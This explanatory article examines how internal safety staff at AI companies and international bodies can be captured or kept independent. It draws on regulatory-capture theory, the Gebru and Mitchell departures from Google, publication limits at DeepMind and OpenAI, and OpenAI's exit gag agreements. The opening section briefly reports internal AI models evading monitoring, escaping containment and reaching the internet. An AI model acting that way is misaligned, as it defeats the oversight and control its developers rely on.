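# Capture and independence of internal safety staff at AI developers and intergovernmental bodies

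## Who internal safety staff are and what capture means

Companies that build advanced AI systems employ people to work out how those systems could do harm and to make that harm less likely. International organisations employ officials and experts to do comparable work, such as inspecting weapons sites or reviewing the evidence on a health hazard and writing advice for governments. Both groups often know more about a danger than anyone outside their organisation, but the people who pay them or vote on their budget may have reasons to want the danger to look small.

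Outsiders know much less than AI companies do about the companies' strongest systems, because the companies use these systems internally before anyone else can. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) describes tens of thousands of AI agents at work inside the leading developers at any one time, and a first series of incidents in 2026, all during internal use, in which companies lost some control of a system. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), internal models have evaded monitoring, escaped closed environments meant to contain them, and reached the open internet. Outsiders mostly learn of such events from the company.

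Much depends on whether employees can report what they find and whether they still want to after some years in the job. Independence is the ability to reach, report and act on an unwelcome finding without the consent of those it hurts. Capture is the process by which people whose job is to serve a public purpose come to serve the interest they should be checking.

### Who they are and what they can see

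An AI company's safety staff do several different jobs, though titles vary and people move between them. Alignment researchers study whether a model pursues what its developers intended and how to train it to do so. They work with unreleased models, so they see problems early, but they usually decide nothing beyond their own experiments. Evaluation teams test a model before release for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon. Their results inform the launch decision, but someone else generally sets the launch date. Trust-and-safety staff monitor how people use the product, write rules for users and close accounts. They see misuse that no test predicted and have power over individual cases, but they have little say in whether the product should exist. Policy staff draft the company's positions and often its safety framework, the published rules for testing models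 and for deciding when one is too dangerous to release. They may hear the executives argue without seeing the raw test data.

A risk officer is the one member of this group whose job description may include the power to say no, and few companies have one. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the frameworks of 12 developers, and 8 of them got zero for having an executive risk officer. Anthropic scored highest, at 75%, for its Responsible Scaling Officer, whose duties include approving relevant decisions to train or deploy a model. Even there the framework left it unclear whether the officer makes the risk decisions or advises on decisions that others make. Seven of the 12 scored zero on internal audit. Yet 10 scored at least 50% for setting out how they decide whether a model may go ahead. Most of these companies, in other words, had written down a procedure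 for the decision and had provided much less for anyone to push back on it. (The scores measure what documents promised in 2025. A company can have a strong informal veto, or ignore a formal one.)

International organisations divide the work differently. Member states make the large formal decisions. The permanent staff, called the secretariat, include a head, scientific and legal officers, and in some bodies inspectors. They work alongside people on secondment, whom a government or company lends for a time and often continues to pay. Inspectors rely on what a state lets them see and what they find in their samples. Scientific officers see the draft before the delegates do, which matters because delegates mostly negotiate over the text they are given. Founding treaties commonly forbid officials to take instructions from any government, but governments still try to instruct them.

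### What staff can do, and what it costs

The economist Albert Hirschman named two responses to an organisation in decline: voice (complaining from within) and exit (leaving). Most of what safety staff can do is some form of voice, whether mild or forceful.

An officer with a formal decision right can refuse to sign. This delays the launch, and the officer takes the blame, particularly if the danger never appears, even though a successful refusal would prevent it from appearing. Staff can persuade without a formal title, but they need credibility, and a researcher whose earlier warnings came to nothing will have trouble convincing people the next time. Influence through research and drafting is slower but can last longer. Whoever designs the test for a dangerous ability partly decides what counts as dangerous, and the employer may later have to follow the resulting document or revise it publicly.

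Safety staff can also do authorised work with outsiders, such as writing joint papers, briefing officials, and helping visiting evaluators like those who carried out pilot assessments at Anthropic and OpenAI. This is fairly safe for the employee because the employer has permitted it. The employer gives up some control but can usually withdraw permission. Staff can also sign a joint letter without permission. This embarrasses the company, and acting as a group gives the signatories some protection, although management can see who signed.

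A whistleblower is an insider who reports wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it, such as the board, a regulator or a legislature. Whistleblowers can lose their careers and face large legal bills, and their employers may be investigated. Leaking to the press seems less harmful to the insider as long as nobody traces the leak. But it also affects colleagues, because employers naturally respond by restricting access to information, and safety researchers need broad access.

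Hirschman treated exit as generally requiring no sacrifice unless loyalty held a person back, and voice as requiring time and effort. This fits a customer who switches brands, but it fits an AI safety researcher poorly. AI companies often pay partly in shares that employees earn over several years, and a person who leaves gives up those not yet earned. The researcher also loses access to the models, logs and meetings, so their knowledge immediately starts to go out of date. The employer loses a skilled worker, but possibly one it found troublesome. If the most worried people leave first, those who remain are less worried on average, even though nobody has changed their mind. A threat to resign can strengthen voice until it is carried out. After resigning, a person may briefly draw public attention to their concerns, but not if they have signed a non-disparagement agreement, a contract that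 forbids criticism of the employer.

### What capture means

The theory of capture developed from the study of regulators, who work for the state and supervise an industry from outside. In its best-known statement, *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), Stigler proposed that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and is run mainly for the industry's benefit. An industry can use the state's coercive power to obtain subsidies, keep out new rivals, hinder substitutes or fix prices.

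One of Stigler's tests used the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. The equation was L = a + bF + cH + dR, where L is a state's weight limit, F the number of trucks per 1,000 farm workers, H the average length of a railway haul and R the share of roads with a good surface. Farmers wanted heavy trucks, so b should be positive. Railways with long hauls had less to fear from trucks and less reason to fight them, so c should be positive too. Both were, as was d, and the equation accounted for half of the variation between states in the limits on four-wheel trucks. (The word itself came from elsewhere: Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, point out that Stigler's article never used the phrase "regulatory capture".)

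This kind of evidence can mislead, because a rule may suit an industry by accident or because it also suits the public. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, therefore require stronger evidence. Under their definition, capture directs regulation "consistently or repeatedly" away from the public interest and towards the industry's, through the industry's own intent and action. Anyone who alleges capture should give an account of the public interest that argument or evidence could overturn, show that policy moved away from it, and show that the industry acted deliberately and effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the move. They accept that this test will miss some real cases, but think it is far more common to find capture where there is none. Their example is an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney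 general, told a railroad president that the railroads' regulator would lean further towards the railroads' view as it aged. Later writers repeatedly quoted the letter as proof of capture, but it proves only that Olney predicted it. A similar prediction about a safety team in an executive's email would have the same weakness.

Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off with no regulation or an entirely new regulator, from weak capture, where the industry's influence reduces the benefit of regulation but doesn't eliminate it. Similarly, a weakly captured safety team at a company finds fewer problems than it should but is still worth having, while a strongly captured one does net harm because it reassures people who would otherwise have looked for problems themselves.

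All of this assumes that people act for some gain, usually money. Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, uses "cultural capture" to mean influence that works through identity, status and relationships, without payment or threat. Kwak looked at the American bank regulators who sided with the banks before the crash of 2007–2009, and found it plausible that many of them sincerely believed the banks' case. People more readily adopt the views of those they identify with, look up to or meet socially. Laboratory experiments give this some support. In one, participants gave more money to members of their own group even though the groups were meaningless, and in others, high-status players got better deals even though everyone could see that the status was random. Kwak also describes a 2010 visit to a financial institution by the team setting up a new consumer protection bureau.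 An executive there mistook an employee of the institution's existing regulator for one of the visitors and introduced himself. The employee replied, "No, I'm one of you," identifying with the institution that the regulator supervised.

That story alone proves little. Kwak (2016) concedes in *Cultural Capture in Black and White* that cultural capture need not meet Carpenter and Moss's strict definition, and that in most cases nobody will be able to prove it decided the outcome, because regulatory decisions always have more than enough causes. The same caution applies when a safety team comes to share management's view, since its members may have changed their minds because the evidence changed.

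### What experts see AI companies doing to policy

*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, the most direct study of capture by AI companies, examines their influence on government. Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024. Two interviewees were current or former congressional staff. The rest came from universities, research organisations, advocacy groups, a foundation, and think tanks in the United States, the European Union and Britain. The researchers did not approach anyone then affiliated with a developer of general-purpose AI. They showed interviewees a table of ways an industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most at the time. Two people coded the transcripts independently.

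Agenda-setting (steering which problems and solutions get discussed) came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, and advocacy (ordinary lobbying) in 13. Academic capture (influence through research money and computing power) came up in ten, information management (selectively releasing or withholding facts) in nine, and status and media capture in seven each. Most interviewees did not think that companies had already captured American AI policy, though many disliked how much influence the companies had. These counts reflect the opinions of people who had a list of mechanisms in front of them, at a time when there was little AI regulation to capture.

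A company can influence its own employees through agenda-setting, information management, status and their dependence on its computers, though lobbying, donations and media campaigns have no obvious use against them. Two further channels look stronger inside a company than outside it. Wei and colleagues set aside private threats as not very relevant to American policymaking, but an employer holds the lawful threat of dismissal over every employee. None of their interviewees suggested that regulators identify with the AI industry, but employees normally identify with their company to some degree.

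### How capture reaches a safety team

Capture can begin with hiring. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that companies can support academics who already sincerely agree with them, so they don't have to pay anyone to change their view. An employer can select for agreement in the same way every time it hires. Kwak describes similar sorting with the opposite result at the US Environmental Protection Agency, where people who want to protect the environment tend to apply. People who think a company should not build its product at all mostly don't apply to work there, so its safety team starts out with the largest question, whether to build the product, already settled.

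Pay can also lead to capture. In the traditional theory, a regulator may hope for an industry job some day, but a safety researcher at an AI developer already has one and owns shares in the company. A delayed launch or a public scandal can lower the value of those shares, and staff know this without being told.

Safety staff also depend on their employer for access and computing power. Managers decide which models, logs and meetings a team can access, and how soon before a launch. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees said that academics who use a company's computing power may end up doing research that is useful to the company. Researchers inside the company use the same machines and have fewer alternatives.

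*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes pressure on safety teams to narrow the scope of their work or to sign off early so that a product ships on time. Among the staff who stay, those who find ways to approve releases get a reputation for being constructive, and may be promoted to run the team within a few years. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) also attributes the failure to incentives and organisation rather than incompetent individuals, and concludes that developers' self-evaluation is structurally incapable of ensuring safety. That conclusion is stronger than the argument supports, because bad incentives are a reason to expect blind spots but don't show how often an internal finding stops a release anyway.

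Safety staff also come to identify with their colleagues through shared lunches and late nights. *Frontier AI Auditing* points to research on groupthink, in which members of close-knit teams censor their own doubts and explain warnings away together. Kwak's status effect probably applies too, since everybody tends to admire the colleagues who build the most capable models.

The last step is the hardest for staff to notice, because their job changes. They are first asked to "find out whether this is safe to release", then to "make this safe enough to release by March", and later to "write the section that explains why it is safe". Each task is honest work that somebody should do. But a team that does only the third has stopped checking anything, even if its members have never lied or felt any pressure.

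Carpenter and Moss require intent, but the steps above can occur without anyone intending to sway safety staff, as when an employer simply wants to ship a product on time. Many plausible cases will therefore fail the strict test. "Cultural capture" describes them better and is a weaker claim.

### Five conditions for independence

Motives are hard to establish. Arrangements are easier to check. Companies already have one profession that tries to build independence into employment, internal audit, whose members examine an organisation's controls from within. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, describe the two main supports: auditors report directly to the board, and the design gives them unrestricted access to internal information. There is a price either way. In-house auditors raise more doubts about independence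 than an outside firm does, and an outside firm raises more worries about security. (Some proposals go further, and would give safety teams protections like those of an independent agency.)

Problems can also arise outside reporting lines and access. The table lists five conditions, each with a question to ask about any case at a company or an international body.

| Condition | Question | Answer that favours independence |
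|---|---|---|
| Appointment and removal | Who can hire, reassign or dismiss this person, and on what grounds? | Someone whose plans the finding would not upset, and only for stated reasons |
| Pay | Who pays, and does an unwelcome finding cost the person money? | Income does not depend on the product's success or a government's goodwill |
| Access to information | Who decides what the person may see, and can they cut it off? | The person can demand systems, records and samples, and a refusal goes on record |
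| Publication | Who can delay, edit or block the finding? | Nobody whom it criticises, except for narrow reasons such as security |
| Protection | What happens to someone who speaks without permission? | An outside body can stop or reverse retaliation |

A good answer to one question doesn't make up for a bad answer to another. For example, an inspector with a permanent job but no access has nothing to report. Publication looks like the weakest point at AI companies, judging by their written commitments. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave all 12 developers a zero for committing to let outside evaluators report their findings without suppression. Employees can hardly count on that freedom if outside evaluators aren't promised it.

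None of the five questions is about how a person feels about the employer. A researcher may like the company, own its shares and defend it to friends, and still report a bad result on time and in full. That researcher still serves the public purpose and so is not captured. Loyalty can even help, because it gives people a reason to stay and to argue. The company's interest and the public's also overlap a good deal. For example, no developer wants its model to help someone poison people.

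Disagreement with management is not a reliable sign of independence either. A company that loses nothing by tolerating an internal critic can do so for years, noting each objection and launching anyway. The critic may also be wrong, or may be speaking for someone else. Carpenter and Moss accept that unions and activists can capture a regulator just as an industry can. A seconded official who defies the head of an international organisation may be doing what the lending government wants.

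## Google's ethical AI team and control over what staff publish

Publishing is often the strongest way for researchers inside a company to be heard. A published paper reaches regulators, journalists and other firms' engineers, and managers can't quietly shelve it. Companies therefore usually read their researchers' papers before anyone outside does. In late 2020 Google told its ethics researchers to withdraw a paper, and within three months both leaders of the team had gone.

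### The team and its paper

Margaret Mitchell, a computer scientist, joined Google in 2016 and formed a small team for "ethical AI research" in late 2017. Timnit Gebru became its co-leader in September 2018. Gebru had already helped show that commercial face-analysis software worked almost perfectly on white men but badly on Black women. One of the products was from Microsoft, her employer at the time.

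*What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* (Simonite, 2021) describes a team of about a dozen people whose main job was research. Mitchell also wanted to change Google's products, and sometimes wrote the code herself because the team had no regular supply of engineers. The team had no power to order changes, so it relied on persuasion. Gmail stopped using gendered pronouns in its suggested replies after a team member had a quiet chat with an engineer. Google's cloud division adopted the team's invention of model cards, short documents that state where a system works well and where it fails. The team also helped persuade Google to limit its face-recognition service to public figures and vetted media customers, even though this meant giving up possible revenue to Microsoft and Amazon.

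The paper was *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a survey of the known risks of large language models (AI systems trained on large amounts of text). Gebru and Mitchell wrote it with Google colleagues and outside academics, including the linguist Emily Bender. It covered the models' environmental impact and the biases they pick up. Columbia Journalism Review quotes one of its conclusions, that relying on "datasets too large to document is inherently risky". Google already used a large language model in its search engine. Jeff Dean, the head of Google's research division, had encouraged Gebru to think about the downsides of such models.

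### Two accounts of a departure

The authors submitted the draft for internal review on 7 October 2020 and received approval a day later, according to Vice. They then sent it to a conference. About six weeks after the approval, Megan Kacholia, the manager of Gebru's manager, gave Gebru a week to withdraw the paper or remove her name and those of several colleagues. Gebru recalls that Kacholia said product leaders and others in the company found the work unacceptable but did not clearly explain why.

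Kacholia also gave Gebru's manager, Samy Bengio, a document listing the paper's supposed flaws and told him to read it to Gebru but not send it to her. According to Gebru's notes, the document contained no requests for specific edits. Its criticisms were that the paper treated topics "casually" and was too bleak, and it included the claim that Google had engineered all its own uses of these models to avoid the problems. Gebru wrote a six-page answer asking how to revise the paper. Kacholia replied by asking her to confirm that she would withdraw the paper or take Google's name off it.

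On 1 December Gebru offered to take her name off the paper if Google told her who had reviewed it and how, and set up a more open process for later papers. Otherwise, she said, she would leave after taking time to steady her team. In an email the same day to an internal list for women at Google's AI lab, she accused the company of silencing marginalised people and told colleagues to stop writing diversity documents because they made no difference. Kacholia rejected her conditions the next day and wrote: "The end of your employment should happen faster than your email reflects." She added that parts of the email to the list were inconsistent with what Google expects of a manager.

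Dean gave Google's account in a message to staff, which Platformer published in full in *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*. He wrote that the authors had shared the paper a day before its deadline, although Google requires two weeks, and had submitted it without waiting for reviewers' comments. A "cross functional" team then found that the paper didn't meet Google's standard because it ignored newer research on making models more efficient and less biased. According to Dean, Gebru had demanded the names of everyone consulted and their exact feedback, and said she would leave if she didn't get them. Google accepted this as a resignation.

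Gebru answered, "I hadn't resigned", as quoted by Information Age. She had asked for conditions and said she would respond after her holiday. She wrote to the internal list that she had told Google's public relations and policy staff about the paper before writing it, and in two months had heard nothing from them except requests for updates.

The two sides mostly agree on the events but disagree about what to call them. Gebru offered to leave at a later date, on a condition, but Google chose the date. Google's complaint about lateness looks weaker than the rest of its case. A staff group found in Google's review data that most approvals came just before the deadline and 41% came after it, so the two-week rule mostly went unenforced and managers could choose when to invoke it. The group was protesting against Google, so its figures should be treated with some caution. Dean also wrote that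 he and Kacholia made the final decision on the paper. They then handled Gebru's departure while she was contesting that decision.

It's harder to say how much the paper mattered compared with the email to the list. Gebru blamed racism and sexism as well as censorship, and had complained for two years about the treatment of women at Google. Perhaps Google would have kept an author who fought over the paper but stayed silent about everything else.

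Mitchell defended Gebru publicly and wrote a script to search her own work email for notes she had kept on alleged discrimination. Google suspended her in January 2021 and dismissed her on 19 February. In a statement to Axios, quoted in *Google fires another AI ethics leader* (2021), the company cited "multiple violations of our code of conduct, as well as of our security policies", including the removal of confidential business documents and other employees' private data. Bloomberg's *Google fires researcher Meg Mitchell, escalating AI saga* (2021) quotes a post in which Mitchell wrote that the team was "being increasingly punished" for the trauma of Gebru's firing.

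Google's reason may be accurate and still leave a difficulty. Someone who wants to document mistreatment at work generally has to copy material from the employer's systems, and the employer writes the rules on copying. Outsiders could not see the files, so they could not judge whether the penalty fitted the breach. (OpenAI also cited the handling of information when it dismissed three safety researchers in autumn 2026.)

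### Where review turns into control

In prepublication review, an employer reads a paper before its authors submit it to a journal or conference. The usual reasons are sensible. A paper can reveal a trade secret or a customer's data, and a careless one embarrasses everyone who works for the same employer. Outside scientists then judge the work separately in peer review.

Earlier in 2020, Google had also begun requiring researchers to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before starting work on "sensitive topics". Three employees told Dave and Dastin of Reuters that the policy began in June. The topics included China, the oil industry and, according to Insurance Journal's *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists’ Research on ‘Sensitive Topics’* (2020), bias in Google's own services. Reuters' *Google told its scientists to 'strike a positive tone' in AI research* (2020) reports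 that Google asked authors in at least three cases not to cast its technology in a negative light. One senior manager told researchers writing about recommendation software to "take great care to strike a positive tone", but added that this didn't mean hiding from the real challenges. Google declined to comment on the report.

When reviewers check a paper for secrets, they can point to the sentence that reveals one, and the author can cut it, usually without losing the finding. A quality check can work the same way if the reviewer names a missing study and the author adds it. Review becomes control over findings when the reviewer objects to the conclusion itself, because the author can then satisfy the reviewer only by reporting something else. This control is easiest to exert late in the process, when the reviewers are anonymous and include the people whose product the paper criticises.

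By that standard, the review of Gebru's paper went wrong. Dean objected that the paper left out research, which authors can normally fix in a revision, and Gebru asked to revise it. Google instead asked that the paper be withdrawn or Google employees' names removed. In Google's defense, a company doesn't have to lend its name to work it considers weak, and the outside authors could still have published. But readers would not have known that Google's own experts shared the concerns. The conference published the paper in 2021 with Gebru's name on it and Mitchell's lightly disguised as "Shmargaret Shmitchell".

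Google changed its procedures in February 2021. ARY News' *Google pledges changes to research oversight after internal revolt* reports that research executives told staff they were testing a questionnaire to assess a project's risk and guide authors through review, and that most papers would need no extra vetting. Soga TV's *Google rethinks how it handles ‘sensitive’ employee exits* describes Dean's announcement that human resources staff would review "sensitive" departures and that Google would more than double its retention staff. A questionnaire would probably have spared Gebru the surprise, but it would not have settled who decides when authors and a product team disagree.

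### What ethics staff told interviewers

Three interview studies from the same period suggest that Google's team was, if anything, better placed than most. The studies are now dated, as most of the people interviewed worked on fairness in ordinary software, before AI developers began to publish safety frameworks. *Owning Ethics* (Metcalf, Moss and boyd, 2019) draws on interviews with 17 people, most of them with formal responsibility for ethics at large companies with offices in California. *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2020) draws on interviews with 26 people at 19 organisations. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) draws on 25 interviews, four of them with machine-learning workers outside ethics.

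Ali and colleagues found that ethics staff generally could not require a change before a launch, and depended on product managers for time and money. They also asked ten product managers they knew at large technology firms about ethics teams. Only one of the six who replied had heard of such a team at their company. Of the 26 people in Rakova and colleagues' sample, 14 worked alone on these problems, and 11 did so as volunteers outside their official job. Several groups at a workshop Rakova and colleagues ran wanted a veto that no other consideration could override.

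Companies reward measurable results, and avoided harm is hard to measure. One person Ali and colleagues interviewed had been an intern at a firm that depended on user engagement. His team had to prove that the firm would lose more money by leaving harmful material alone than by slowing its spread, and he never saw strong enough evidence. Others adapted. One woman rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with engineers and offered to help them make a better product. This tactic works for harms that also make the product worse, but it would have left her with no argument against a harm that made the product more profitable. A person who relies on it can drift towards the company's view of the problem without changing her mind. Metcalf and colleagues noticed something similar in the checklists and software tools that ethics staff built to fit in with engineers' habits, which could give the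 impression that ethics "has been done".

The evidence on burnout is thinner. A few of the people Rakova and colleagues interviewed in late 2019 described stress, and some had left their organisations by October 2020. One man told Ali and colleagues that he quit because he expected to be the person who found a problem just before a launch, with no protection if he reported it. Frequent reorganisations made the work harder, because staff without authority rely on personal relationships. One intern had three bosses in three months. *Beyond the Algorithm* (2026) also reports emotional and moral fatigue among practitioners who keep raising concerns about fairness. These studies can't show how common any of this is. Ali and colleagues approached more than 150 people, and many refused because of confidentiality agreements or legal advice. One of Ali's co-authors worked at Google Research, so their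 paper may well have gone through prepublication review itself.

### Publication at Google DeepMind and OpenAI since 2025

Google merged Gebru's old lab into Google DeepMind in 2023, and commercial secrecy has since played a larger part in reviews there. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that DeepMind was holding back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months, and that researchers often had to convince several colleagues before they could publish, according to Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025). ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* reports that managers blocked some papers altogether, including ones with sensitive information about the company's Gemini models. DeepMind replied that researchers learn early under the rules what they can publish, which saves them wasted work, and that it still publishes hundreds of papers a year, according to Berkowitz's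 summary.

Keeping methods from competitors is a legitimate purpose, and nothing in these reports shows DeepMind suppressing a finding about danger. But a paper on a weakness in Gemini is also sensitive, and it has to pass the same reviewers. Companies have similar power over outside evaluators, whose reports they can often redact. Researchers who can't publish also have less work to show other employers, which makes it harder for them to leave.

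In autumn 2026, some of DeepMind's British staff discovered that their contracts forbade them to criticise Google for life, after two researchers who had resigned over Google's military work drew attention to the clause. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* reports that a Google executive told staff on 30 October that the company would not enforce it against people who leave. Google has dropped the lifetime restriction for new hires and says staff can raise concerns with senior leaders through internal channels. Existing contracts still contain the clause, and one employee thought an unenforceable clause could only be meant to intimidate people.

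OpenAI's dispute was about economic research. Tom Cunningham, an economist on its research team, left in September 2025 after concluding that it had become difficult to publish high-quality work there. Wired's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company’s Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy* reports that his parting message described a growing tension between rigorous analysis and acting as the company's "de facto advocacy arm". Four people told Wired anonymously that OpenAI had become more guarded about releasing studies of AI's economic harms, and that this had contributed to at least two departures. Miles Brundage, who had led a policy team at OpenAI that included some of its economists, had already left in October 2024. He explained in *Why I’m Leaving OpenAI and What I’m Doing Next* that he left partly for "more freedom to publish".

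Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, answered Cunningham's criticism in a memo to staff, arguing that the company should build solutions as well as identify problems. According to Particle News, OpenAI also said that its economic research had grown under its chief economist and remained rigorous. Particle News adds that the team reports to the chief global affairs officer. This arrangement is awkward because a company's global affairs staff argue its case to governments. Kwon has a point that a developer can act on problems that a university economist can only describe, but the public still needs to know how large those problems are.

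Cunningham declined to comment to Wired, so the public case rests on anonymous sources and internal messages. If they are right, the effect would be hard to detect from outside. Suppose a company's economists finish ten studies, six with welcome results and four with unwelcome ones, and the company publishes all six welcome studies but only one of the others. Every published study may be accurate, but readers see six welcome results for each unwelcome one, when the real ratio was three to two. Around the time the dispute became public, OpenAI reported that its products save business users 40 to 60 minutes a day, according to DigiconAsia. That figure may be accurate, but a reader can't tell from the report whether OpenAI also has an unpublished estimate of how many jobs the saved time is equivalent to.

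## OpenAI's exit agreements and the 2024 "right to warn" letter

Until May 2024, OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, used exit agreements to keep some control over former staff, even though they no longer needed a manager's approval to publish. Anyone who refused to sign risked losing shares they had already earned.

### What the papers required

OpenAI's employees often receive most of their expected pay as equity, which vests (becomes theirs) over time. In 2024 the company was private, so holders could normally sell only in a tender offer, a sale OpenAI organised with investors it had approved. OpenAI could therefore pressure departing employees by threatening to cancel their equity or refusing to let them sell it.

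Most of what outsiders know about the terms comes from documents leaked to Kelsey Piper, a reporter at Vox. A departure letter required employees to sign a general release within 60 days to keep their vested equity. A release normally waives the employee's right to sue the employer, but OpenAI's also included several other promises. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, an online post meant to list everyone affected, quotes the main ones.

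The employee promised not to make disparaging or derogatory statements about OpenAI to anyone in a way reasonably calculated to harm its reputation. The promise had no end date. The clause listed "disparaging" separately from "defamatory", so on a literal reading it also covered true criticism.

The employee also promised to keep the agreement's terms "completely confidential" permanently. Former staff therefore couldn't explain their silence, and a journalist who called twenty of them and heard no complaints might reasonably have concluded that they had none.

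Anyone who broke these promises became liable for "all damages OpenAI might incur", with no upper limit. OpenAI was worth about $80 billion at the time, so if a court had blamed a blog post for a 0.1% fall in that value, the writer would have owed $80 million. A court was unlikely to do this, but someone reading the contract could not be sure of that. Piper wrote in her first story, in a passage that Willison quotes, that people who signed and later broke the agreement could also lose their vested equity.

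Another clause forbade employees to interfere with OpenAI's relationships with staff, suppliers or investors. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* interpreted this as a ban on almost anything that might hurt the business. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, thought it only stopped people from taking those relationships for themselves.

Some employees had much less than the 60 days. In two cases that Vox reviewed, the documents expired after seven days, which left little time to find and consult an employment lawyer. When one employee asked for another week to study them, a company representative repeated the deadline.

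Employers often pay departing staff for a promise of silence, usually with severance money they would not otherwise get. OpenAI instead threatened to take back vested equity, which the staff already owned, if they did not make the promise. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that such a threat was "egregious and unusual".

In April 2023, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, signed the founding documents of the company that held its employees' equity. These documents, which underlay the letters, gave OpenAI discretion to cut a dismissed employee's vested equity to zero and to decide who could take part in tender offers. When one former employee hired a lawyer and refused to sign, OpenAI stopped threatening to cancel his equity and told him he would be shut out of future sales. He would still have owned the shares, so OpenAI could truthfully say it had taken nothing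 from him, but he would have had no way to sell them until the company went public, if it ever did.

### Kokotajlo's choice

Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 as a governance researcher to forecast AI progress. According to a New York Times report republished by NZ Herald, he urged Altman in 2023 to "pivot to safety". Kokotajlo said that Altman said he agreed, but little changed. Kokotajlo resigned in April 2024, telling his team that he no longer trusted OpenAI to behave responsibly as its systems approached human-level intelligence.

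He refused to sign the exit papers. He valued his vested equity at roughly $1.7 million, while TIME reported about $2 million. In an online discussion started by the user simeon_c, he estimated that he had given up at least 85% of his family's net worth. If the equity was worth $1.7 million, the family had at most about $2 million and would have been left with at most about $300,000.

Kokotajlo was willing to give up all this money for a fairly narrow freedom. He could give his opinion of OpenAI but not reveal what he had seen there, because the confidentiality agreement he had signed when he joined still applied. He wrote that he didn't yet know what he would want to say, but wanted to remain able to criticise the company later. *Daniel Kokotajlo (researcher)*, an encyclopedia article, records that he kept the equity in the end.

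An imaginary colleague with the same $1.7 million in equity signs the agreement and, a year later, wants to write a critical post. If she thinks there is a 5% chance that OpenAI will take her equity over it, her expected loss is $85,000 before legal fees. The post earns her nothing, and most of its benefit goes to the public. She may be nearly certain that OpenAI would never sue a safety researcher over reasonable criticism, since it would look terrible, and still decide not to write. OpenAI could penalize her without suing by leaving her out of the next tender offer, and she would have to bring a lawsuit herself to challenge that.

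Nobody knows how much criticism the agreements deterred, but some people who signed felt no such pressure. One former employee, who had since joined METR, which tests AI models, wrote in reply to *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* that fear of a financial penalty had never affected their decisions. They cared more about being known for keeping agreements, so that AI companies would trust them with confidential information. Hilton, who had also signed, thought the contract's effect depended mainly on how constrained people felt, and suspected that some had never noticed the clause.

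The post estimated that more than 500 former employees might have signed, and noted that some people on its list now evaluated AI systems or advised on policy, including at government institutes. It argued that the public could not trust such people to assess AI companies while they were secretly bound to silence by one of them. Hilton objected that evaluators avoid disparaging companies anyway, to look impartial, and that several of these jobs require people to give up their equity. His point is fair as far as their official duties go, but an institute can't manage a conflict of interest it doesn't know about, and anyone who signed had promised to keep the agreement secret.

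### How the terms became public

Kokotajlo's remark about his family's wealth spread widely online, and Vox reported the terms on 17 May 2024. Altman replied the next day that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not if people declined to sign. He apologised for the provision and said, "i did not know this was happening and i should have". Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019, that his team had noticed it about a month earlier, and that the delay was his fault.

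Vox then published the documents. Kwon had signed a letter that made vested equity conditional on the release, and Altman had signed the holding company's papers. Vox asked how the clauses could have got there without Altman's knowledge, and OpenAI did not directly answer. Altman's signature does not prove that he knew about the clauses, because chief executives do sign long legal documents without reading every page, but it does mean that he had approved the powers he was now apologising for. Fortune (2025) reports that Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, accused Altman in a court declaration of having lied to employees about how much he knew. Markov, by then employed by Anthropic, a competitor, made the declaration in support of a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

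Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024) reports that Altman, Kwon and Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, took questions about the agreements at a staff meeting on 22 May. Their answers did not satisfy everyone. An employee who resigned soon afterwards wrote in an internal channel that his trust in the leadership "has been completely broken", according to CNBC's *OpenAI ex-employees worry about company’s control over their millions of dollars* (2024).

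On 23 May OpenAI wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled any vested equity and never would. According to CNBC, it also promised to remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and to release former employees from existing ones "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual". In a mutual provision, the company also promises not to disparage the employee. Piper believed the exception covered Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, and probably the Anthropic leaders who had come from OpenAI.

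Some of OpenAI's emails released people from the non-disparagement clause, while others said only that the company did not intend to enforce the agreement. The former employee at METR noted that their original contract could be changed only in writing signed by both sides, so it was unclear whether an email was legally binding. Another, who had worked at OpenAI in 2017, realised that the email let them criticise the company but not mention that the agreement had existed, and had to ask for permission to mention it. When *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* appeared, only five people had publicly said that OpenAI had released them. Piper, who was in touch with many more, was confident that the company had released nearly everyone who left after 2019, and that people who had signed earlier could get a release by asking.

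### Similar terms at Anthropic

Anthropic had also used secret non-disparagement agreements. Neel Nanda, a researcher who left in 2022 after six months, confirmed that he signed one in exchange for a cash payment. He had no equity to lose, and later thought he had undervalued his freedom to speak. Anthropic released him from the agreement when he asked.

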